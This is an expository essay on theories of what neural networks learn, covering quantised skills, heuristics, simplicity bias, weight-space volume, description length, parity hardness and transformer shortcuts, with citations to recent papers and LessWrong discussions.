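The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks. For a power law it is roughly proportional to n^−α, so

L_n − a ∝ n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model learns is proportional to its parameter count N, and its excess loss falls as N^−α. The amount of text can also limit how many skills a model learns. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, with D examples in total it learns only the skills for which D × p_k is large enough. The number of these skills grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*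 (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that go through a limited collection of text several times. Repeating the text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to predict whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at a different time, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

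Results for real language models were less clear. In Pythia, a family of open models, α was about 0.083. At that rate, halving the excess loss takes about 4,000 times as many skills, which fits the idea of a vast collection. But the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, but acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's weights would have to change to predict them better. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

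More recent work supports the idea of separate learning events. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, fell within a short stretch of training and levelled off again. These drops had similar shapes, and the number of tokens being learned declined over time as a power law. From the drops' shared shape and timing, they could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. When they gave more weight to texts with many tokens that a model was about to learn, the loss on unseen text fell 11 per cent faster. But their method fits a single main drop to each token, so they can't tell whether one skill or several caused it.

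Skills seem to depend on one another, contrary to the original model's assumption. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 91 small tasks at many points in training. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The models mostly learned tasks that combined two operations, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals, after they had learned each operation separately. This fits an ensemble whose later rules build on earlier ones.

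The power law by itself is weak evidence for discrete skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data by measuring only two properties of a text: how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that Michaud and colleagues' model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

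The quantisation hypothesis also doesn't explain why each skill should need its own share of the parameters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They prove that the best solution for a simplified network with room for N features is to keep the N most useful ones, where usefulness is the frequency of a task times the feature's importance to it. Training also makes rare tasks harder for small networks to learn. When a small network trains on an example of a rare task, its weights change, but updates from common tasks overwrite the change before the next example arrives. A large network soon handles the common tasks so well that they cause only weak updates, so what it learns from rare examples can accumulate.

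To test this, Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Models learned less well when the same number of examples was spaced out in widely separated batches, as the overwriting account predicts. The larger models also succeeded on pairs of tokens they had never seen, so they had learned the structure of the tasks and not just the examples.

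Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly enough to include retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A model could therefore learn thousands of separate skills in order of usefulness, and many of those skills could be exact procedures rather than heuristics.

### The heuristics hypothesis and the stochastic parrot

The LessWrong post makes the stronger claim that the pieces are heuristics, which it defines as "local, interpretable, and simple" functions learned from the training data. Its claim that heuristics are "all there is" means that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what neural networks compute, and that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. A model may still search or plan, but it uses heuristics to do so. The more tentative claim that heuristics are "all you need" means that learning more heuristics and more ways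 to combine them would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence and beyond. The author guesses that fully explaining a single prediction might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics.

The post cites evidence that a network trained on the board game Othello relies on such rules. The neurons for ranges of numbers that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama are also consistent with this view. The post adds that simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complex structures, so the evidence is probably biased in favour of heuristics.

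*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* concedes that some versions of its hypothesis are impossible to refute, because a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour. Its definition of a heuristic adds to the problem by including exact logical operations that never give a wrong answer. In the comments, one reader pointed out that logic gates are easy to understand individually, but a computer made of them is not. Another suggested limits that would turn the idea into a real hypothesis, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in the layers below. The author preferred to do more empirical work before committing to any such limit.

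The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a model, unlike a human speaker, has nothing to communicate and no listener in mind, and that its text seems coherent because readers supply the meaning themselves.

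This is mainly a claim about meaning, so evidence about how a network works can't settle it. Even a very short program that predicted text perfectly might count as a parrot if it had learned only from text. The part about stitching together observed sequences is easier to test. That description fits n-gram rules well, but induction heads can reproduce sequences that first appeared in the prompt, and layered rules can respond to a category such as "athlete" however it is worded.

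### Too many sentences to store

The main objection to all such accounts is that language has too many combinations to memorize. If a writer has ten reasonable choices for each token, a sentence of 20 tokens has 10^20 possible versions, ten million times the number of tokens in a training set of 10^13 tokens. Almost every long sentence is therefore new, and no model can have stored the right continuation for each one.

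The objection is decisive against a lookup table, but much weaker against rules that can be combined. In a test discussed under the LessWrong post, GPT-4 decoded words whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It did especially well with a shift of 13, the most common one online, which suggests memorisation. But it also did better on short shifts than on long ones, even though short shifts such as 1 are rarer than 13. One reader took this as evidence of a general procedure that makes occasional mistakes. The author replied that the model might have rules for moving each letter by one place and a limited ability to chain them. Twenty-six such rules, applied repeatedly, would decode any shift.

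Whether a network learns rules that combine depends partly on its training data. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) derive an approximate priority for each new computation: how often the data require it, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, raising a number to the eighth power is much easier to learn for a network that can already square. They tested the idea on pairs of logical tasks in which the answer to the harder task depended on the answer to the easier one. When the harder task was only slightly more common, the networks learned the easier one first and could build on it. When the harder tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, and the results suggested that they used direct shortcuts. The tasks were the same in both cases, so a network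 that can combine rules may still learn shortcuts if its training data make them easier to learn.

An ensemble of heuristics can produce grammatical text, keep a consistent style, stay on topic and reproduce facts that occur often in the training text, all without logical inference. It can even complete a familiar argument. After "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is", different heuristics favor "mortal" because it fits the topic and the grammar, repeats an earlier word, and appears in thousands of copies of the same example.

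A mass of heuristics should fail where the usual continuation is wrong. If someone changes one word of a famous riddle so that the answer changes too, most of the heuristics will still favour the old answer. The model should also do badly when a text requires a rare rule it never learned, even if the rest of the problem is easy. Long chains of reasoning should be harder still. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, ten steps are all right about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37 per cent. The hypothesis therefore has difficulty explaining the models' success on open mathematical problems, unless they can catch and correct their own mistakes.

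## Does training favour simple functions?

A lookup table, an algorithm and a set of heuristics can all fit the same training examples, and a large network can represent any of them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that networks have enough parameters to fit even random labels. Something besides the training loss must therefore determine which solution a network learns. Many researchers think it is a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simpler functions among those that fit the data. If this bias is strong and "simple" means having a short program, it would push networks towards short programs.

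### Counting the settings of the weights

The main argument for a bias towards simple functions is based on how many settings of the weights produce each function. Take a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen of these settings produce a constant function, which gives the same output whatever the inputs are. Eleven other functions, such as "both inputs are 1", have one setting each, and three of the 16 possible functions have none. A setting chosen at random therefore produces a constant function 59 per cent of the time, although only two of the 16 functions are constant.

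Larger networks can have a far greater imbalance, because a simple function leaves many weights free. If a neuron's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any value without changing what the network computes. Suppose each weight takes 8 bits, and one function fixes 100 weights while another fixes 200. The simpler function then has 2^800 times as many settings. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weights.

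Kolmogorov complexity gives a general limit. Suppose random weights produce a function f with probability P(f). A code that gives likelier functions shorter names can specify f in about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. K(f) can't be much larger than that:

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and so P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f))

where c is the length of a description of the network's design and of the way the weights are drawn. Complex functions must therefore be rare. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a bound of this kind to argue that many networks should have an exponential bias towards simple functions.

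But the inequality doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common. If the weights were the entries of a lookup table, filled in by coin flips, every function, simple or complex, would be equally likely. Only experiments can show whether real networks behave differently.

Boolean functions, which give 0 or 1 for every combination of on-off inputs, make a convenient test case. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits records the entire function, and a compression algorithm can estimate its complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a strong simplicity bias in a network for Boolean functions, and again in much larger networks for two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs).

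Sterkenburg describes a later experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues, published in Nature Communications in 2025. They drew random weights for a network and recorded which Boolean function each draw produced. They based their measure of complexity, C, on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. The probability of a function was roughly proportional to 2^(−C), so each extra bit of complexity halved it. The result hardly depended on the distribution of the weights, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

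Even so, a random network need not compute something simple. About 2^k functions have a complexity of k bits, so as complexity rises, the number of functions grows about as fast as the probability of each one falls. A simple correct function becomes the likely result only once training data rules out most of the others. Suppose the correct function has a complexity of 20 bits and a probability of 2^−20, and that nearly all other functions behave like coin flips on the training inputs. With ten yes-or-no examples, about one in 1,000 of those functions fits by luck, and together they are about 1,000 times as probable as the correct function. With 40 examples, the correct function is about a million times as probable as all the lucky ones combined.

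### Random search and gradient descent

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests how far stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on small batches, finds the same functions as drawing weights at random until a set fits the training data. The researchers trained standard networks many times until they made no errors on the training set, and recorded how often each function came up. They then estimated how often random weights would give the same function, counting only weights that fit the training set perfectly. The two probabilities correlated well, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both. The researchers conclude that most of the bias comes from the networks themselves, and that the choice of training method has a smaller effect.

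A more general version of this idea, the volume hypothesis, is that solutions that work on new data fill a much larger volume of weight space than solutions that don't, so almost any method that reaches a low training loss will probably find a good one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes an extreme test called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* describes another test, in which researchers added wrongly labelled examples to the training data. Solutions that also fitted these examples had significantly smaller volumes.

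Other experiments seemed to contradict the hypothesis, because random sampling produced networks that fitted the training data perfectly but did badly on new data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting experiments had used training sets of different sizes. For small binary networks, they estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The example with 10 and 40 training examples suggests that this is because random sampling does badly while functions that fit the training data by chance still outnumber the correct one.

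Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network that theorists often use. It proves that the hypothesis holds for networks that are deep relative to their width, but not for those that are wide relative to their depth, which need gradient descent to generalise well.

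Language models train on trillions of tokens, but some patterns appear far more often than others. The counting argument is therefore strongest for patterns such as English word order, which appear in almost every sentence. For a task that appears only a dozen times in the training text, many complicated functions would fit all the examples, and what the model learns should depend much more on the details of gradient descent.

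### Do language models prefer simple sequences?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested language models more directly. They designed small languages in which a formula built from a few operations generates a sequence of numbers. The languages are so limited that the researchers could find a sequence's shortest formula and use it to measure the sequence's complexity. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gave exponentially higher probabilities to sequences with short formulas, and the effect was stronger in larger and better versions.

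GPT models with random weights, which had never seen any text, also preferred continuations that kept the whole sequence simple. The preference therefore doesn't require training, although GPT-3 could also have learned it from its training text, which contains many regular sequences. An untrained network with this preference can predict better than chance if the true sequences are also simple.

The bias isn't limited to one kind of data either. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, into the shape of images and gave them to convolutional networks, whose design suits photographs. The networks were still biased toward the correct labels over random ones. The researchers also used trained networks to compress the labels of several datasets. Even with the compressed weights and decompression code included, the result was much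 smaller than the plain labels for most of the tables and for the image sets.

The compression results are direct evidence that trained networks can have shorter descriptions than the labels they fit. The preference for simple number sequences is weaker evidence, because a network can favour simple outputs without being a short program. An induction head continues any repeating sequence, and a large collection of rules for counting up, counting down and alternating would also favour sequences with short formulas.

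### Small weights and short programs

Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one type of network, small weights are closely related to short programs. The network is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly and adds a position to its context on each pass. With no limit on the number of passes, it can carry out any computation. Its weights have constant precision, which means each is a multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum.

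To measure the size of the weights, divide each one by δ, raise its absolute value to a fixed power p of at least 1, and add up the results. Weight decay usually corresponds to p = 2. Let N(f) be the smallest total for any looped transformer that computes f. Musat's theorem is

N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the total, so a network with a total of N has at most N non-zero weights. Any neuron without a non-zero incoming weight is useless, and removing all such neurons leaves at most about N neurons. A program can then describe the network by listing which neurons feed which. Identifying the source of each connection takes about log₂ N bits. Everything else, including the values of the weights and the code that simulates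 the transformer, takes at most a number of bits proportional to N. The program is therefore about N × log₂ N bits long. Since K(f) can't be larger than that, N can't be much smaller than K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The other half turns a program into a network. It stores the shortest program for f, which is n bits long, in a large square grid of weights that are nearly all zero. There are so many ways to place the non-zero weights that, for very long programs, each one's position stores almost log₂ n bits, so about n / log₂ n of them are enough. A small circuit reads the grid cell by cell and copies the program into the context, where a fixed part of the transformer runs it.

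The match is close only for very long programs. The formula in Musat's proof implies that the grid needs about 376,000 non-zero weights for a program of a million bits, 7.5 times the theorem's limiting value. The grid still needs about twice the limiting value for a program of a trillion bits.

Musat also shows that if training found the weights with the lowest possible sum of loss and weight penalty, and the penalty had the right strength for the task, the resulting description length would be close to the shortest possible for sufficiently complex tasks. But Musat writes that the main results are "only about the global optima, without discussing the training dynamics". They are also "limited to Turing-complete looped networks with constant-precision weights". Standard language models don't loop while they predict a single token, although writing out a chain of thought gives them another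 kind of loop. It also seems unlikely that gradient descent would find a program hidden in a sparse grid.

The theorem doesn't strengthen the counting argument. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers whose weights are independent random draws. Almost none of these networks have small weights if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, and almost none ever produce output if that number stays finite. Musat leaves open whether the networks with a growing number of non-zero weights might favour short programs in some other way.

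For networks without loops, circuit size may be a better measure of simplicity than program length. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations. A program can add thousand-digit numbers by repeating a few lines, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the adding step for every digit. Musat describes a theorem by Arthur Jacot (2025) about residual networks, which, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running total. The theorem uses the size of the smallest circuit that can approximate a function to set upper and lower limits on how small a network's weights can be while approximating that function. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the theorem needs certain assumptions, and that nobody knows whether practical training minimises the measure of weight size it uses.

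### Flat regions and short descriptions

Singular learning theory also links weights to descriptions. It considers the weight settings around a solution that have a loss within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. If the loss is a² + b², the settings within the tolerance ε form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², b can take any value, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. Mathematicians call b a degenerate direction because changing it doesn't affect the network's output.

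Each time the tolerance halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify where the weights must lie. Making the tolerance a million times smaller takes about 20 halvings, which adds about 20 bits for the disc and 10 for the strip. Solutions in flatter, more degenerate regions therefore need shorter descriptions, at least if we ignore the bits needed to locate the region.

*Proof idea*, an early sketch on the forum LessWrong, tries to connect this to program length. In it, a few blocks of a transformer simulate a general-purpose computer and the other blocks store a program for it. A shorter program leaves more of the storage weights free, so it takes up a larger volume of weight space. A Bayesian learner that starts by treating all weight settings as equally likely would then favour short programs. It would be doing Solomonoff induction restricted to programs within certain limits on length,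 running time and memory, and would predict well if some program within those limits does.

One commenter objected that program length needn't play a central role when weights are continuous, because as data accumulate, the learning coefficient matters more and more while any preference built into the starting probabilities fades. The author replied that short programs are preferred automatically because they occupy a larger volume. They broadly agreed on a weaker relationship, in which a short program puts an upper limit on the learning coefficient, after allowing for the overhead of simulating the computer. The coefficient can also be lower for other reasons, so a flat solution doesn't prove that a short program exists. The argument also concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, and *Proof idea* treats gradient descent as only an approximation to it that needs less computation.

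### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers go further and propose that deep learning is a tractable form of program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits the data. They use "program" to mean a procedure built from small steps that each use only a few inputs, so that later steps can reuse earlier results.

Their argument begins with the curse of dimensionality. To approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a method whose parameters depend continuously on the function needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. If ε is 0.1 and r is 2, ten inputs require about 100,000 parameters, but 1,000 inputs require about 10^500. A one-megapixel photograph has a million pixels, yet networks of ordinary size can classify such images. The functions they learn must therefore have a special structure, and proponents think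 this structure consists of steps and reusable parts. Networks suit such functions because they can represent any Boolean circuit with a number of neurons that grows only polynomially with the circuit's size. Depth also helps, since some step-by-step functions need exponentially more neurons in a shallow network than in a deep one.

This is a good reason to think that practical tasks break down into parts, but it doesn't rule out heuristics. Heuristics can also build on one another, as the rules about athletes and events did. The parts could also be approximate, with each answer combining the outputs of many of them.

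The harder problem is how gradient descent would find the program without trying exponentially many. Proponents suggest that programs with shared parts might lie close together in weight space, which would let training build complex programs out of simpler ones, but nobody has made this precise. It isn't clear which program a given set of weights represents. If we gradually change one network's weights into another's, there is no obvious point at which one program becomes the other.

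### Does the universal prior support the argument?

In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, as in Solomonoff induction, each extra bit of complexity halves a function's weight. Sterkenburg argues that this resemblance does not help explain why networks generalise. The experiment's measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, is one of many computable measures, and no computable predictor has the guarantee that makes Solomonoff's mixture special. In Sterkenburg's view, the experiment identifies one particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data suit it.

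The two kinds of simplicity can differ greatly. A short program can print the first million binary digits of pi, but Lempel-Ziv finds almost no repetition in them. A learner whose bias followed Lempel-Ziv exactly would treat the digits much like random noise.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any set of starting probabilities can count as a preference for simplicity, but they think universal induction is still necessary. Their argument starts from a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits, and it gives f(0) = 9. There are 19^16 functions that fit the three examples, split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

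Past experience can't justify expecting some kinds of function over others, because we would have to generalise from earlier problems to new ones, and the same count applies there. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection against Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that a preference for simplicity works because real data share simple structure. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute that the preference has worked so far, but say that past success can't be its ultimate justification.

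Their own justification rests on what a learner can access. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command. Let q stand for all the information a learner already has, including software and programming languages, and let the programs in Solomonoff's mixture consult q for free. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, for any rival predictor p and any data x,

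loss of the mixture on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x | q) + c

where I(p : x | q) is the information about x that p's code contains beyond what is already in q, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on p, q or x. A rival can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code already contains part of the answer. They also prove that no short procedure can be expected to create much information of this kind. Since q includes every programming language the learner has, the original choice of language matters much less.

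This is a good argument for using the mixture as a standard, but it doesn't refute Sterkenburg's point about real networks. A trained network doesn't run the mixture, so the mixture's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs. They recommend studying how close the bias of successful designs is to universal before any training. Sequences that look random to a compressor but come from a short, fast program would make a useful test. If a network learned them from few examples, its bias would have to go beyond the repeated patterns that Lempel-Ziv detects.

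## Why might gradient descent miss the shortest program?

Even if short programs fill more of weight space than long ones, training still has to reach a short one. Gradient descent starts from random weights and reduces the loss in small steps, using limited data and a network with a fixed number of layers. Each of these conditions can keep it from reaching the shortest program, even when the network could represent that program.

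### Parity gives no partial credit

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A one-line program can compute it by starting at 0 and flipping the answer at each 1. Researchers often study a harder version, in which only some positions count and the learner has to work out from examples which positions those are.

Suppose a network must compute the parity of ten digits in its input and already computes the parity of nine. The tenth digit reverses the answer half the time, so the network still predicts no better than a coin flip, and the nine steps it has learned do not lower its loss. A network learning to add numbers, by contrast, lowers its loss even if it gets only the last digit right.

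A short calculation shows how weak the signal is. Write the label y as +1 or −1. The part of a weight's gradient that depends on the label is an average of y × g(x) over the examples, where g depends on the input and the current weights. With n positions there are 2^n possible parities, one for each choice of positions that count. On random inputs these parities are uncorrelated with one another, so if g is never larger than 1 in size,

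(average of y₁g)² + (average of y₂g)² + … ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all 2^n parities. A typical average is therefore no larger than about 2^(−n/2). For 40 positions that is one part in a million, and a learner would need about 2^40 examples, or a trillion, to distinguish it from sampling noise.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem by Michael Kearns to show that, under the standard mathematical model of gradient descent, training cannot learn every parity function on n bits in a number of steps polynomial in n. Yet ordinary networks can represent any of these functions with a number of neurons proportional to n.

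Furman and colleagues prove that training can face very flat regions even when the loss has no dips above its lowest point to get stuck in. They study tree tensor networks, simplified networks in which each node multiplies and combines the outputs of the nodes below it. These networks have no such dips if their weights are as small as they can be for the function they compute. But near one half-learned solution for full parity, in which all n digits count, the downhill path has almost no slope at the start. Moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 64 digits, halving the distance divides that limit by 2^33, or more than eight billion.

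The difficulty also depends on the network's design and starting weights. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that gradient descent can learn any parity in a network specially constructed to carry out Gaussian elimination, a textbook method for solving systems of equations. In practice, though, gradient methods find full parity no easier to learn than parities of fewer positions, even though full parity uses every position and so leaves none to search for.

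In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) measured how well two ordinary networks learn parity when half of the digits count. They were a multilayer perceptron, which is a stack of neuron layers without attention, and a small transformer. In 10,000 training steps, the perceptron reliably learned parity on strings of up to 16 digits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 digits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16 digits from 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. When every batch was new, it failed on strings longer than 10 digits. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on strings of 18 digits, where guessing gets 50 per cent.

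| Training examples | Training set, 10,000 steps | New strings, 10,000 steps | Training set, steps in proportion to data | New strings, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised its training set. With 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit the training set in 10,000 steps, but with 100,000 steps it did and learned the rule. Paren's tentative explanation is that more varied data weaken the useful part of each gradient relative to the noise.

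Paren also gave some examples the wrong label. The transformer handled these errors better than the perceptron, which often memorised them, but the transformer had more trouble with long parities. In another test, the input contained five easy clues, each right 60 per cent of the time, and one parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks mostly failed to use the parity when it had ten or more digits. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the two types of network can only be compared loosely.

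Still, both networks reached perfect accuracy on 16-digit strings after training on only an eighth of the 65,536 possible ones, even though a vast number of other functions fit those examples. So when training can reach the parity at all, networks can evidently learn it rather than memorise the examples.

A function with a short program can still be complex in a way that affects whether a network learns it. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes a bias in transformers towards functions with low sensitivity, whose output rarely changes when one digit of the input does. Changing any digit reverses full parity, so by this measure it is as complex as a function can be. For most patterns in text, though, even a partial solution improves predictions. For example, a model that has learned only that a noun comes next predicts the next word better than one that hasn't.

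### A better objective can still be hard to minimise

The ordinary training loss doesn't include the length of the model's description, so an obvious remedy is to add it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that suitable objectives exist for transformers. As the network's size and depth grow, the lowest value of such an objective comes within a constant of the length of the data's shortest description, whatever the data are.

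The practical version replaces each weight with a probability distribution and counts the bits needed to state it. Weights that cluster around a few shared values need few bits, and a weight whose exact value doesn't matter needs almost none. Gradient descent can minimise this objective because it changes smoothly with the weights.

The researchers tested it on full parity. To see how low the objective could go, they also built a correct transformer by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into weights, and started one training run from those weights.

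| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favoured the correct solution, whose description was more than 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights didn't find it. In a simpler test, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the shared values. Training merged them into one broad cluster, whereas the good solution used several narrow ones. Musat's theorem doesn't show that training would find such a solution either, because it covers only the best possible weights.

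Ordinary training objectives can even lead a network away from a perfect solution. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started small recurrent networks at weights that perfectly predicted artificial languages, including balanced brackets and a tiny fragment of English. Further training, with the usual penalties on large weights or with no penalty, made the networks worse on new strings. A network can always lower its training loss a little by fitting accidents of a finite sample.

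Training to minimize description length kept the perfect solutions or found shorter ones nearly as good. For the fragment of English, it cut the network from 870 bits to 414, and the loss on new strings ended 2 per cent above the theoretical optimum, compared with 21 per cent under a penalty on squared weights. But this measure of description length doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so Abudy and colleagues had to use a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found that the correct solution for one simple language was an optimum under description length but not under the common objectives. Language models train on so much text that accidents of the sample should matter little for common patterns, though they could still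 matter for rare ones.

### A single pass has no loop

The one-line program for full parity repeats the same step for every digit. A transformer can't loop within a single pass, so it must finish in a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of tokens. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied what transformers do instead to simulate finite automata, which are machines that are always in one of a limited number of states and update that state after each symbol. Parity needs two states, odd and even.

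A network with one layer per symbol could imitate the machine step by step. Liu and colleagues call a much shallower solution a shortcut, and prove that one of reasonable size always exists. Their construction combines the updates before applying them. One round computes the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, the next joins pairs into fours, and so on, so 100 symbols need about seven rounds. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention counts the ones and the neurons compute whether the count is odd. For some more complex automata, a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length.

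The researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. These networks probably avoided the difficulty with parity described above because they received the correct state after every symbol, so solving parity for just the first few symbols already lowered the loss. On a harder automaton, transformers could fail when most of the intermediate states were missing from the training data. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, still succeeded.

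For parity, the transformers' accuracy fell when the share of ones moved away from the 50 per cent used in training, and it dropped sharply on longer strings. LSTMs stayed perfect in both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers counted the ones but had to learn separately which counts were odd. A random string of 100 digits contains 75 or more ones only about once in 3.5 million times, so such counts almost never appear in training. A network like this combines an algorithm with a lookup table, since it counts by a general method but stores the answer for each count. Transformers that wrote out each state and attended mainly to recent states also stayed perfect, because writing and rereading let them work in a loop.

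### Short programs can be slow

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 LessWrong post, disputes an argument from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* on the grounds that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. According to that argument, a program that searches for good actions, by generating many candidates and picking the best, is much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation. If training favours short programs, it should therefore produce networks that search.

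The post replies that the shortest programs are often hopelessly slow. A very short program can sort a list by shuffling it until it is in order, but 20 items have 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. A network might be able to do only 50 steps in sequence, and training optimizes for the best approximate answers within that limit. Computation used to compare candidate answers is not available for improving a direct guess. A shorter description brings little benefit, because the number of weights is fixed. According to the post, the result "might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics", except in tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

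Several readers disagreed. One expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to make search more efficient. The researcher John Wentworth objected to the narrow definition of search. In his view, a general search method takes any of a wide range of problems and returns a plan, and good methods spend little time listing candidates. People, for example, mostly think about subproblems and analogies. Another reader argued that a bundle of heuristics couldn't invent a steam engine without a very long process of trial and error.

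Another objection was the counting argument from the previous section, but according to the post, that argument needs extra assumptions. If a model is just one square grid of weights, almost every setting of the weights computes a function with no description shorter than the grid itself.

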